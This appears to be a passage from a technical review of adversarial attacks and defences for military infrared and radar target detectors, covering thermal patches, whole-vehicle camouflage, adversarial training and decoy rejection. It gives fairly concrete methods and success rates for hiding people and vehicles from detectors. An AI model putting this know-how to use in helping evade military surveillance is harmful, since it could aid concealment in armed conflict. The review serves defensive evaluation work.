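Zhang and Wang's method lost 16 to 24 points on clean images, while the best version lost 5 to 8. On M³FD, SALC without the brightness rankings scored 71.2 on clean images and 61.3 under attack, so the rankings account for only part of the gain. Training took about nine hours on RTX 4090 hardware, which supports the view that computing power is rarely the obstacle.

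The robust scores may be too high. On M³FD the attack lowered the best version's score by only 4 points, while Zhang and Wang's own detectors lost at least 16 points under a similar budget on ordinary photographs. The attack's ten steps may not be enough to find the most damaging changes, and running a longer attack would be an easy way to check.

Adversarial training also lowered scores on blurred images, an effect that clean scores do not capture. When Zhao and colleagues blurred the M³FD images, the ordinary detector scored 57.3, Zhang and Wang's method 41.0 and the best version 52.4. Blur is common in long-range thermal footage, so this loss could matter more to an army than a few points on sharp images. Under random noise, however, the best version did better than the ordinary detector.

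The brightness rankings may suit military vehicles less well than street traffic. A tank can be much warmer than the ground just after driving and colder than the ground the next morning, so its place in the ranking would be unstable. An enemy could also use insulation to change that place.

### Pixel training against thermal patches

*Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations* (Wei, Yu and Huang, 2023) describes an adversarial patch that can be made in half an hour from one kind of insulating material. The patch looks uniformly cold, so the attacker optimises only its shape and position. In simulation, it hid a pedestrian from an ordinary YOLOv3 detector 94% of the time. The success rate fell to 60% with the best shape in random positions, 54% with simple shapes in the best position, and zero with simple shapes in random positions.

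Adversarial training reduced the 94% to 65%. Wei and colleagues cite the single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues for this training. Also in simulation, Zhao and colleagues tried the same kind of patch on the best version of their much newer detector, and it still succeeded 66% of the time. The brightness rankings had improved on SALC by only 6 points. Detectors that resist small pixel changes are thus still easy to fool with a piece of insulation, just as robust image classifiers often fail against attacks that were not used in their training.

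### Training on cold patches

*Thermal Topology Collapse* describes a test in which the training examples matched the attack. The researchers wanted a single pattern that would hide any pedestrian in any pose. The pattern is a 6 by 6 grid of blocks with curved edges, each either present or absent, and its width is a quarter of the person's height. Wearable packs that stay at about 24°C for up to ten hours form the cold areas.

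A search program finds the pattern by starting with 50 candidates and improving them over ten rounds. It scores each candidate by the detector's average confidence across all the images, with simulated wrinkles, shifts and sensor noise. The attacker needs those confidence scores but not the network's weights or gradients. On one dataset, even random search found a pattern that worked 55% of the time, compared with 62% for the full method.

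In the physical trial, the researchers photographed people wearing the packs with a 384 by 288 pixel camera. In the 232 images, the packs hid 92.59% of the people that an ordinary YOLOv3 detector would otherwise have found. The rate was 100% from 4.8 to 6 metres and fell to 85% at 8.4 metres, where the person filled less of the image.

They then retrained YOLOv3 on the MFNet dataset, mixing attacked and clean images five to one, and measured the attack's success digitally.

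| Detector and attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary detector | 86.21% |
| Ordinary detector, with software that tries to restore the image | 66.09% |
| Retrained detector, original pattern | 28.16% |
| Retrained detector, pattern optimised again | 36.89% |

This improvement is much larger than the one pixel training gave against a thermal patch, and most of it remained under a defence-aware attack. But that second search used the same family of curved blocks as the training, so it did not test patches with other shapes.

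More seriously, the study does not report the retrained detector's accuracy on unaltered images. Training on five attacked images for every clean one could easily lower that accuracy, and the attack success rate would not reveal the drop because it counts only people whom the detector finds without a patch. If the ordinary detector found 90 of 100 unpatched people and the retrained one found 70, they would find about 12 and 44 with patches on. The retrained detector would still be far better under attack, but it would miss three times as many unpatched people.

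The researchers also did not test the retrained detector on people wearing real cold packs. The 92.59% comes from a physical trial without a defence and the 36.89% from a digital trial with one, so the difference between them does not measure how much training would help outdoors.

Changing the network might bring part of the same benefit as adversarial training. On MFNet, DETR, a transformer-based detector with no adversarial training, missed 47% of people when the patterns were optimised against it. That protection is not dependable, since a related transformer detector missed 72% of people on another dataset.

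### Random patches as a cheaper substitute

If thermal patches are so simple, random shapes may be good enough for training. Strack and colleagues pasted squares of random size, angle and position onto images of people, filling each with black, uniform noise, or the original image inverted so that warm areas became cold. They also trained the detector to label the squares as a separate class, "patch".

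For comparison, they trained other detectors on adversarial patches. The table gives AP for people, averaged over five training runs. The last attack is a deliberately harsh test because it uses a finely textured patch that nobody could make from hot and cold material.

| Training | No attack | HotCold Block | Fine-textured patch | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.0 | 36.2 | 20.7 | 1 |
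| Random patches | 91.9 | 65.8 | 50.9 | 1 |
| Random patches, with patch class | 93.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 1 |
| Adversarial patches | 92.6 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 5 |
| Adversarial patches, with patch class | 94.0 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 5 |

Training with random patches worked about as well as training with adversarial ones and took a fifth of the time. Neither reduced clean accuracy. On a second set of 97 images, training with random patches raised AP against Wei and colleagues' patch from 50 to 91. Training with inverted squares alone gave an AP of 78.6 against HotCold Block, which makes sense because inversion makes a warm body look cold, as insulation does.

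Strack and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfitted the detector to the patches used in training. This may be because the program made a new patch only once every 15 passes through the data, so a run of 50 passes would have used three or four. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against training on a few fixed patches than against adversarial training in general.

In the overhead car tests, random patches alone helped very little against a defence-aware patch. They may work better in infrared because random squares are closer to what an attacker can build. But the infrared scores rest on limited evidence. The main test set has 84 images with 154 people, and the paper does not make clear whether the attacks were optimised again for each trained detector. If they were not, the scores only measure protection against an enemy who has not studied the defence.

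### Tests on real vehicles

Thermal attacks also work on vehicles. Wei and colleagues put a piece of insulation on a vehicle and filmed the vehicle from various angles and distances. An ordinary aerial vehicle detector missed it in 696 of 750 frames (92.8%). *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) describes aluminium stickers that were designed on a three-dimensional thermal model and hid two real Mercedes cars from an ordinary Faster R-CNN detector 91.5% of the time. In the examples shown, stickers of random shapes did not hide the car.

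Wei and colleagues tested adversarial training only on the pedestrian detector. Zhao and colleagues trained on vehicles but tested the insulating patch only on pedestrians. A vehicle may be harder to disguise than a person, because its engine and exhaust produce far more heat than a body and it has much more surface to cover.

Random-patch training would be easy to try on military vehicles, because the footage used by van Lier and colleagues is public and its infrared images already have labelled boxes. Pasting cold shapes onto the vehicles in those images would show whether the method works at ranges of kilometres. The physical tests on people covered distances from a few metres to just over 15 metres.

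### Patterns that switch

All of these attacks use patterns fixed in advance, as does training on a stored set of patches. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a panel that can change its pattern while in use. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and they present the panel as a way to protect military assets. Applying up to 2.5 volts in either direction changes the emissivity of each of its 24 cells by 0.32 without changing the cell's temperature. In thermal images, the two states appear 2 to 3 degrees apart.

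They designed one pattern for fields and another for city streets, and tested both on people. They first made static versions from foil and insulating tape, then used the switching panel. The table gives attack success rates.

| Pattern | Foil and tape: field | Foil and tape: city | Panel: field | Panel: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | 82.4% | 52.8% | not reported | not reported |
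| Made for fields | 91.2% | 31.0% | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Made for cities | 68.6% | 80.4% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the nearest figure in the detailed results, 91.18%, is for foil and tape. The panel reached at most 82%. Choosing the right pattern for the scene still raised its success rate by about 14 percentage points, and a fixed pattern lost much of its effect when its wearer moved from the field to the city.

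Chen and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained detector, but the cold-patch study hints at what might happen. Optimising the pattern again raised its success against the retrained detector from 28% to 37%. An enemy using cold packs would have to rearrange every garment to exploit that, whereas one using a panel could send out new voltages, perhaps within hours of capturing a detector.

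Twenty-four cells with two states each allow nearly 17 million patterns, too many to collect one by one. A defender could instead draw new random grids throughout training, so the detector would have no fixed set to memorise. Testing that detector against a panel optimised to defeat it would show whether the small number of cells limits the attacker enough for this defence to work.

Switching could also reveal the panel. Real surfaces warm and cool gradually, so software that compares successive frames might detect a block of a vehicle changing by 3 degrees at once. The enemy could avoid this by switching only when he believes the vehicle is not on camera.

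## Whether training on flat patches protects against whole-vehicle camouflage

An enemy with time and a workshop can cover almost the whole outside of a vehicle with an adversarial pattern, which changes far more of its appearance than a patch on the roof or door. Patches are easier to train on because a program can paste them onto any labelled photograph, whereas camouflage would require a three-dimensional model of each vehicle and software to render it from every side. Developers would therefore like patch training to protect against both.

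The best evidence comes from tests of person detectors against adversarial clothing. A detector trained only on square patches had almost no defence against the clothing, while one trained on a mixture of patches and faint noise kept about three fifths of its score. For vehicles, there is good evidence about camouflage attacks but hardly any about defences against them.

### From a patch to a painted vehicle

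A flat patch viewed at an angle $\theta$ from straight on fills only $\cos\theta$ of the area it would fill head-on. At 80 degrees this is 17%, so a patch on the roof is almost invisible from the road. A pattern over the whole body avoids this problem, but it has to fit curved panels and work when only part of it is visible, since no camera sees all of it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), most of them at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, compared partial and full camouflage of a car in *FCA*. In simulation, a pattern covering everything except the glass, tyres and lights cut the YOLOv5 detector's rate of correct detections from 92% to 32%. An earlier pattern on the roof, bonnet and doors cut it to 73%. The researchers then stuck printed patterns on a toy car and took 144 photographs from different directions and distances. YOLOv5 scored 100% against the earlier pattern and 65% against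 full coverage. Three other detectors fell below 30% against full coverage.

Full coverage also helps the camouflage work when something blocks part of the view. With at least 70% of the simulated car body hidden, the pattern still fooled YOLOv5 in 73% to 98% of cases, depending on the distance.

These simulated results depended heavily on how realistically the software drew the car. *ACTIVE* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a project with South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, moved the *FCA* pattern from its original renderer to a game engine that models reflections. The YOLOv3 detector's AP rose from 52 to 92, close to the 99.6 it scored on a plain car, because light reflecting off the bodywork hid much of the pattern. *ACTIVE*'s own pattern, designed to fit any vehicle, cut the AP to 7 in the game engine.

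Some of the effect occurs even when the pattern isn't optimised to fool a detector. In a wider set of simulated views, YOLOv3 had an AP of 91 on cars in normal paint, 70 on cars with a random pattern, 60 on cars with an ordinary camouflage pattern and 20 on cars with the adversarial one. Ordinary camouflage alone thus produced more than two fifths of the drop seen with the adversarial pattern. Noise patches on roofs had a similar effect on overhead detectors. A detector trained mostly on civilian cars may therefore have trouble with a vehicle in standard army paint. A defender could address that part of the problem without adversarial training, by collecting pictures of vehicles in many colour schemes.

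### Patches and faint noise together

*PBCAT* gives the fullest account of whether patch training extends to patterns that cover a whole object. Its training examples contain a strong change in a small area and a weak change everywhere:

$$\delta = P(\delta_p \odot M) + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \quad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

Here $\delta_p$ is the change inside a square patch, $M$ is a mask that switches off half of the square, $P$ pastes the result onto the object, and $\delta_g$ is the faint noise over the whole image. The program builds each example as follows.

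1. Give each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so that the detector also keeps seeing objects without one.
2. Place the square at a random position near the middle of the object's box. If the position were always the same, the detector could learn to work out the box from the patch.
3. Divide the square into 64 sub-patches and measure the average size of the loss gradient in each.
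4. Keep the 32 sub-patches with the largest gradients, where a change does the most damage, and alter their pixels by up to 64 brightness steps out of 255.
5. Alter every pixel in the image by up to 4 steps.

The detector then learns from these examples by free adversarial training. When an object's box is square, the patch covers 16% of it and the active half covers 8%. The test clothing covers most of the wearer and can be any colour, so the test attacks went well beyond those used in training.

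The researchers trained the Faster R-CNN detector on ordinary photographs of 80 kinds of object and tested it on people. In one test, they pasted an adversarial patch onto people in real photographs. In the others, they rendered a three-dimensional human figure against 130 backgrounds, in clothes with either a repeating or a camouflage-like texture. All the attacks were defence-aware. The table gives AP for people.

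| Defence | Photographs: clean | Photographs: patch | Drawn figure: clean | Drawn figure: repeating texture | Drawn figure: camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Software that finds and removes patches (Jedi) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 88.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Training on square patches | not reported | 35.4 | not reported | 1.6 | 0.8 |
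| Square patches and noise | not reported | 72.8 | not reported | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected sub-patches and noise | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Removing patches was useless against clothing, since there is no separate patch to find, and training on square patches was no better. The detector trained on square patches also scored slightly worse against patches than the undefended one, which is odd for a network trained on them. By contrast, training on patches more than doubled the AP of Strack and colleagues' infrared detector under attack. Something may have gone wrong in the square-patch training run, so the scores of 1.6 and 0.8 are weak evidence about what patch training could achieve if it worked properly.

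The rows with noise are more informative. Training on noise alone gave a fair amount of protection against clothing, even though the noise changed no pixel by more than 4 steps. Adding square patches raised the score against patches from 56 to 73 but lowered the scores against the two clothing textures from 31 to 25 and from 40 to 20. The detector apparently overfitted to flat squares, much as radar classifiers overfitted to the type of attack they met in training. The comparison is imperfect because the detector trained on noise alone came from an earlier project. The scores against clothing rose well above those for noise alone only when the program broke up the squares and kept the most damaging pieces.

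An enemy who had not studied the defence would do much worse. The ordinary detector had an AP of 32 and 54 against two kinds of patch made using that detector, while the defended one had an AP of 91 and 86 against the same patches.

### How fragile the gain is

The protection against clothing depends on training settings that have no obvious connection with clothing. Under the repeating texture, the best setting gave an AP of 60.2 in some of the paper's tables and 63.3 in others. AP fell to 14 when the program kept a random half of the sub-patches instead of the most damaging half, to 19 when it kept the top 70%, and to 20 when it treated every pixel as its own sub-patch. *PBCAT* describes no separate images for choosing these settings. If the researchers chose them using the same tests, the best figures somewhat overstate the protection, and a developer facing an unknown pattern would not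 know which setting to pick.

Training on larger patches weakened protection against larger patterns. With 16 sub-patches, doubling the side of the square cut AP under the repeating texture from 51 to 25. The score against ordinary patches also fell, from 78 to 63. The researchers guess that the network lacked the capacity to learn from such examples, or that the patches destroyed too much of the object. The second explanation fits poorly with the limit of 64 brightness steps, which should leave the object recognisable.

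If capacity is the problem, training on whole-vehicle camouflage could fail in the same way. But unlike a large square, a camouflage pattern drawn on a three-dimensional vehicle follows its curves and leaves the wheels and windows bare, so it may be easier to learn from, though a developer would have to test this.

The gain also varied with the type of detector. On FCOS, which finds and labels objects in a single pass, the full method raised AP under the repeating texture from 0 to 55, but only to 26 under the camouflage texture. AP against patches rose only slightly, from 54 to 58. DN-DETR, a transformer, showed the reverse pattern, scoring 16.8 against the repeating texture and 56.8 against the camouflage. An army that changed its detector would have to test the defence again.

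Clean AP fell by less than a point on photographs of people and rose by 6 points on the drawn figures, whereas Zhang and Wang's detector lost a third of its clean score. However, *PBCAT* reports clean scores only for people, and its detector also detects 79 other kinds of object. Clean AP could fall further for trucks. Across all 80 classes, the full method raised AP under patches from 18 to 38, but those patches covered no more than 5% of an object's box.

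The physical evidence in *PBCAT* is four videos from the teams that invented the two textures. The ordinary detector often missed the people in the videos, and the defended one found them in most frames. *PBCAT* gives no counts, and the clothes predate the defence, so nobody had optimised them against it.

### A pattern on a real car

Most tests of full coverage on physical vehicles have used tabletop scale models. Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, wrapped a Peugeot 307 in printed film, and they believe theirs is the first measured test of full coverage on a real vehicle. They took 394 photographs of the car before and after wrapping, from all sides, at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up. The detectors were ordinary, with public weights. The table gives the percentage of cars the detectors missed, including results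 from simulation and from a scale model.

| Setting | YOLOv5: plain | YOLOv5: camouflaged | YOLOv8: plain | YOLOv8: camouflaged | RT-DETR: plain | RT-DETR: camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 28.8% | 59.5% | 29.2% | 63.2% | 13.1% | 63.3% |
| Scale model | 31.6% | 19.8% | 39.7% | 47.3% | 32.8% | 62.8% |
| Real car | 3.9% | 17.0% | 4.7% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Of the cars that YOLOv5 would otherwise have detected, the pattern hid about 43% in simulation and 14% in reality. For RT-DETR, a transformer, the shares were 58% and 2.5%. Even without the pattern, the detectors did far better on real cars than on simulated ones, which may explain part of the camouflage's apparent strength in simulation.

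YOLOv5 missed fewer of the camouflaged scale models than of the plain ones, so for that detector the scale model was not the intermediate case that Di and colleagues describe. A scale model is therefore a poor guide to how many real vehicles a detector will miss. The pattern did reduce YOLOv5's precision from 97% to 45%, meaning that more than half of the boxes it drew were wrong.

The pattern may not have caused the smaller differences on the real car. The plain and camouflaged photographs were taken about a week apart, in different light and from different camera positions. Two older detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN, missed fewer cars with camouflage than without it (12.7% against 14.1%, and 10.4% against 13.6%), which the pattern can hardly have caused. If about half of the photographs show the camouflaged car, RT-DETR's 2.5% is about five pictures. Only YOLOv5's 13-point rise is much larger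 than this kind of variation.

A determined enemy could do better, for several reasons. The pattern came from earlier work on a different car and detector (YOLOv3). Di and colleagues had to stretch it, blend the seams and enlarge it from the size of a 1:24 model to fit the Peugeot, and they think this damaged it. They also counted every box with a confidence above 0.25. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the detectors would have missed at least as many cars and probably more. RT-DETR may have resisted the pattern largely because the pattern wasn't designed against a transformer. In the *PBCAT* tests, the undefended DN-DETR, also a transformer, had an AP of only 2.4 when the patch targeted it directly.

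### Dusk and the view from above

Di and colleagues took 200 more photographs of the camouflaged car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the cars, less than half its daytime rate, while Faster R-CNN missed 0.5% and SSD missed none. They conclude that dim light hides the pattern's fine detail, so the detector relies on the car's outline. But there are no evening photographs of the plain car for comparison. SSD missed 14% of plain cars by day but no camouflaged cars in the evening, which suggests that the evening pictures were easier for some other reason, perhaps the distance or the angle.

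*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on lighting. The team photographed a 1:24 model car about 1,200 times for each pattern they compared. YOLOv3's AP on the plain car stayed between 91 and 92 in strong, normal and low light. With their own pattern, it was 30 in strong light, 18 in normal light and 36 in low light. Strong and low light both weakened the camouflage, but it still cut AP by more than half. An earlier pattern was much more sensitive to lighting, with an AP of 23 in normal light and 82 in low light.

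The overhead test produced 26 images from a small drone. Various detectors labelled the camouflaged car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone, but Di and colleagues report no miss rate and no pictures of the plain car from the same height. They argue that an overhead camera captures mostly the patterned roof and few of the wheels, grilles and windows that help detectors recognise a car from the ground.

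Simulations in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) help separate the effects of pattern and viewpoint. The table shows how YOLOv3's AP changes as the camera rises.

| Car | Ground level | 30° up | 45° up | 60° up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.6 | 96.2 | 85.4 | 45.3 |
| *FCA* pattern | 93.4 | 39.8 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
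| *ACTIVE* pattern | 65.2 | 19.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At 60 degrees the detector has trouble even with a plain car, presumably because it learned from photographs taken near the ground. Some of the odd labels in the drone images could have the same cause. At 30 degrees, however, it finds plain cars almost perfectly and the patterns still greatly impair detection, so camouflage does seem to work better from above. This is a problem for drone operators, though a detector trained on overhead images might behave differently.

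### Whether a digital test is enough

*PBCAT* argues that digital tests are enough to evaluate a defence against physical attacks. Printing errors and changes of light weaken such attacks in the real world, so a defence that holds in simulation should hold at least as well outdoors. If that is right, an army could avoid much of the expense of field trials.

Results from the real Peugeot support the premise, as do most of the tests on models. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, also measured their pattern in simulation and in physical tests. The table compares the results using AP scores, except for *FCA*, where the scores are rates of correct detection.

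| Pattern | Detector | Simulation: plain | Simulation: camouflaged | Physical: plain | Physical: camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FCA* | YOLOv5 | 92 | 32 | 100 | 65 |
| *ACTIVE* | YOLOv3 | 91 | 20 | 91 | 9 |
| *ACTIVE* | YOLOv7 | 93 | 42 | 95 | 49 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Average of six | 73 | 8 | 92 | 45 |
| *R-PGA* | YOLOv3 | 53 | 2 | 91 | 28 |

In four of the five rows, the camouflaged object was easier to detect in physical tests than in simulation. The exception was *ACTIVE* on YOLOv3, where the pattern was more effective on a 1:10 scale model than in the simulator. The difference may not be real, because the photographs and simulated views covered different angles and distances, but it shows that a simulated score is not a guaranteed worst case.

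Simulation can also rank the threats in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem. Lou and colleagues tested several published patterns in simulation and on a model car. In simulation, the pattern made with Liang and colleagues' method reduced YOLOv3's AP to 15, and the *ACTIVE* pattern reduced it to 35. On the model car, the scores were 56 and 33. A defender who relied on the simulator would have concentrated on the pattern that was much weaker on the model car.

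The argument also assumes that the simulated attack is as good as the one the enemy will build. An attack made with a crude renderer is an easy test. The *FCA* pattern left YOLOv3 with an AP of 52 even in the renderer that suited it best, while *ACTIVE* brought the same detector down to 9 on a physical model two years later. Passing a digital test against the older pattern would have been little evidence of robustness to the newer one.

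A digital test of the attack also doesn't show how well the defended detector works in the real world when there is no attack. When Wang, Lau and colleagues trained a detector with random patches, its confidence dropped on moving toy cars that carried no patch. A weaker attack outdoors would help little if the defence also worked less well there. Like the pixel test, a digital camouflage test can rule a defence out, but a defence that passes still needs a field trial.

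### What nobody has measured

*PBCAT* tested a defended detector on people, and Di and colleagues tested undefended detectors on a vehicle. It would be a mistake to multiply the two results, as though a defence that keeps three fifths of its score would face an attack only a third as strong, because the clothing attacks targeted the defended detector, while the car's pattern came from another car and another detector.

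The attack papers don't fill the gap, because in their main results Wang, Suryanto, Zhou, Liang, Lou and their colleagues attack standard detectors and no adversarially trained ones. A few of the standard detectors hold up fairly well. Under the *R-PGA* pattern, simulated AP fell from 94 to 67 for GLIP and from 90 to 74 for DINO, two large models with broader training, while for YOLOv3 it fell from 53 to 2. But Lou and colleagues designed the pattern against YOLOv3, so the GLIP and DINO figures show how well those models resist a transfer attack. An enemy could also obtain the larger models and design a pattern against them directly.

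Some protection would plausibly carry over from people to vehicles. *PBCAT* trains on cars, buses and trucks as well as other objects, and one of the textures it resisted imitates camouflage. A vehicle is also rigid, and its wheels and windows usually stay uncovered, so a robust detector would have more recognizable features to use than it has with a person in a patterned suit. However, those features are mostly hidden when the vehicle is seen from above.

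Some newer camouflage is also less conspicuous. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a project with the US Army Research Laboratory, describes making vehicles resemble their surroundings or something common in the scene, so that people overlook them as well. The paper reports that this lowers AP by more than 38%. Such camouflage has little in common with the conspicuous patches in most training sets, so a model trained to ignore those patches might have no protection against it.

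*PBCAT*'s code is public and its detector already recognises cars, so a laboratory could first run the detector on photographs like those of the Peugeot in an afternoon. That would test it only against a pattern made for another detector. A defence-aware test would require optimising new camouflage against the defended detector and wrapping a second car in it. Di and colleagues name the cost of wrapping as a main reason why such trials are rare.

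## Training with decoys, confusers and a reject class

Training a network on more altered pictures of real tanks will not make it reject an inflatable one. The decoy has the outline, the barrel and perhaps the heat of a real tank, and the network was trained to label objects with those features "tank". To reject decoys, the network needs non-targets in its training data or a reject option, and the image must contain something that distinguishes the decoy from a real tank.

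Public radar experiments mostly use confusers instead of decoys. A confuser is a non-target that resembles a target, intentionally or not, and any vehicle left out of training can serve as one.

### How much evidence an image has to supply

Suppose an image is $L$ times as likely to come from a real vehicle as from a decoy, and that a share $\pi$ of the objects in the area are real. The probability that this one is real is

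$$p=\frac{\pi L}{\pi L+1-\pi}.$$

With 20 vehicles and 80 decoys, $\pi$ is 0.2. An image with $L=1$ leaves the probability at 20%, the same as before the image was taken. It takes $L=4$ to reach even odds. Training can teach a network to use the evidence in an image but cannot add any, so if a decoy reproduces a vehicle's echo to within the sensor's noise, $L$ stays near 1 for every network.

A second image can add evidence. If two images are independent and each has $L=4$, their combined ratio is 16 and the probability rises to 80%. In practice the gain is smaller, because a decoy that copies the shape well in one image will probably do so in the next. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, an account of an exercise by the radar satellite company ICEYE, reports that telling decoys from targets depends on repeated views from different angles, image quality and good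 recognition software, as well as on resolution. ICEYE has a commercial interest in that conclusion, so independent error rates would be useful.

A network trained on equal numbers of vehicles and decoys gives probabilities for that mixture, and it is easy to misapply them where the mixture differs. If the network gives an 80% probability that an image shows a vehicle, $L$ is 4. In an area where decoys outnumber vehicles four to one, the formula gives a true probability of only 50%.

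Software that looks for tampering does not solve the problem of accurate decoys either. *Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) describes a detector that rejects radar images that fit poorly with the training data as a whole. This suits images with altered pixels, but an accurate decoy produces an unaltered image that fits the training data well.

### Ways to build in a rejection

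The most direct method is to collect pictures of decoys and give them their own label. The network then learns the differences between an inflatable T-72 and a real one, and the operator learns where the decoys are. But the label covers only designs that have already been photographed. The network will probably assign a new design to whichever class it most resembles, which may well be the real tank.

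Developers can instead put everything that is not a target into one class. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) rates such a "garbage" class as more effective than a threshold on the network's confidence, and notes that most modern detection methods use one. Choosing examples for this class is difficult. Bushes, barns and tractors are easy to learn to reject, but training on them may not help the network reject inflatable tanks.

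A confidence threshold needs no pictures of non-targets. Chow's rule, a classic result in pattern recognition, gives the best place to put it. If a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, accepting the most probable label costs $1-p$ on average, so the system should accept when $p$ is at least $1-c$ and otherwise reject. For a decision to fire, suppose a missed vehicle costs $m$ and a wasted shot costs $s$. Firing is better than holding back when $pm>(1-p)s$, which means

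$$p>\frac{s}{s+m}.$$

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. If a network's list of classes contains only targets, their probabilities always add up to 1, so an object that looks much more like a tank than a truck can get 99% for "tank" even if it is neither.

OpenMax, which Bendale and colleagues introduced in 2016, tries to correct this by measuring how unusual an image is for the class it resembles.

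1. Average the network's final outputs over the correctly classified training images of each class.
2. Measure how far those images lie from their class average, and fit a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, use the curve to estimate how extreme its distance is, lower the class scores accordingly, and transfer the amount removed to an extra class called "unknown".
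4. Reject the image if "unknown" comes out on top, or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

OpenMax also works without pictures of non-targets. However, the *Survey on Open Set Recognition* points out that it does not improve the features the network extracts. If the network gives a decoy and a tank nearly the same features, the decoy lies close to the tank class average and OpenMax accepts it as a tank.

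Outlier exposure does change what the network learns, by training it to be unsure about non-targets. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used the objective

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\big[L(f_\theta(\tilde x),U)\big],$$

where $x$ is a picture of a target with label $y$, $\tilde x$ is a picture of something else, and $U$ assigns equal probability to every class. With ten classes, the ideal confidence for a non-target is 10%, so a threshold can reject it easily. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. The non-targets need no labels.

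### Twenty vehicles and eighty decoys

Whichever method the developers use, someone has to decide how strict it should be. Suppose, with invented rates, that an area holds 20 vehicles and 80 decoys, and that the force fires once at every object the recogniser accepts and always hits. Without a reject option, the recogniser accepts 95% of each. A moderate threshold accepts 90% of the vehicles and 25% of the decoys. A strict threshold accepts 70% of the vehicles and 5% of the decoys.

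| Threshold | Vehicles hit | Vehicles missed | Shots at decoys | Share of shots wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1 | 76 | 80% |
| Moderate | 18 | 2 | 20 | 53% |
| Strict | 14 | 6 | 4 | 22% |

The moderate threshold is a good tradeoff because it avoids 56 shots and misses only one more vehicle. More than half of the remaining shots still hit decoys, even though the recogniser rejects three out of four decoys.

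Whether to move from the moderate threshold to the strict one depends on how much a wasted shot matters. The strict threshold rejects another 20 objects, of which 4 are vehicles and 16 are decoys, so each has a 20% chance of being real. By the rule above, firing at them is worthwhile only if missing a vehicle is worse than wasting four shots. That may be true when the shots are artillery shells. A unit with only six missiles should prefer the strict threshold, because six shots at accepted objects would hit 4.7 vehicles on average, compared with 2.8 under the moderate threshold.

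The share of wasted shots depends as much on the ratio of decoys to vehicles as on the network. With 80 vehicles and 20 decoys, the moderate threshold would waste 5 of 77 shots, or about 6%. A test report that gives the share of wasted shots without this ratio is nearly meaningless.

The enemy can also change the decoys. If the strict threshold rejects only 60% of a new design, and all 80 decoys use it, the force fires 32 shots at decoys and wastes 70% of its ammunition. It still hits 14 vehicles, so its results against real targets would not reveal the problem.

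### Confuser vehicles in radar tests

Researchers tested rejection on radar images well before neural networks became dominant in the field. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, tried to recognise eight types of target while rejecting empty ground and four confusers, two of which earlier work had not used. Patnaik and Casasent (2007), in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, then tested a different kind of filter on the harder ten-class data.

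Researchers working on neural networks returned to the problem under the name open-set recognition. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, a project with the US Army Research Laboratory, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) added a module of binary classifiers to catch unknown objects. They report better results than many open-set methods on a defence dataset and on CIFAR-10. They believed they were the first to address open-set classification for target recognition, but they overlooked the confuser tests of 2004.

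The usual radar test withholds some MSTAR vehicles from training. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats seven classes as known and the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as unknown. This split is demanding because the known classes include the similar BTR-60 and T-62. In the paper's comparison, which included OpenMax, methods that were better at naming known vehicles also tended to be better at rejecting unknown ones, so improving ordinary accuracy may also improve rejection.

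Inkawhich's study at the Air Force Research Laboratory gives the clearest numbers. He first trained a network on about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, of which 90% showed ship-like objects and none showed MSTAR vehicles. He then trained a small classifier on seven MSTAR classes, with only a few images of each, and reused the 100,000 images as the non-targets for outlier exposure. The three remaining MSTAR classes served as confusers. The table shows the AUROC, which is the percentage chance that the classifier is more confident about a random known vehicle than about a random object it should reject, so guessing would score 50.

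| Objects to reject | 5 images per class: ordinary | 5 images per class: outlier exposure | 25 images per class: ordinary | 25 images per class: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MSTAR vehicles | 64.1 | 67.2 | 81.7 | 84.0 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 40.3 | 87.0 | 52.5 | 87.2 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 56.3 | 95.9 | 68.3 | 97.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 15.5 | 95.8 | 22.2 | 95.8 |
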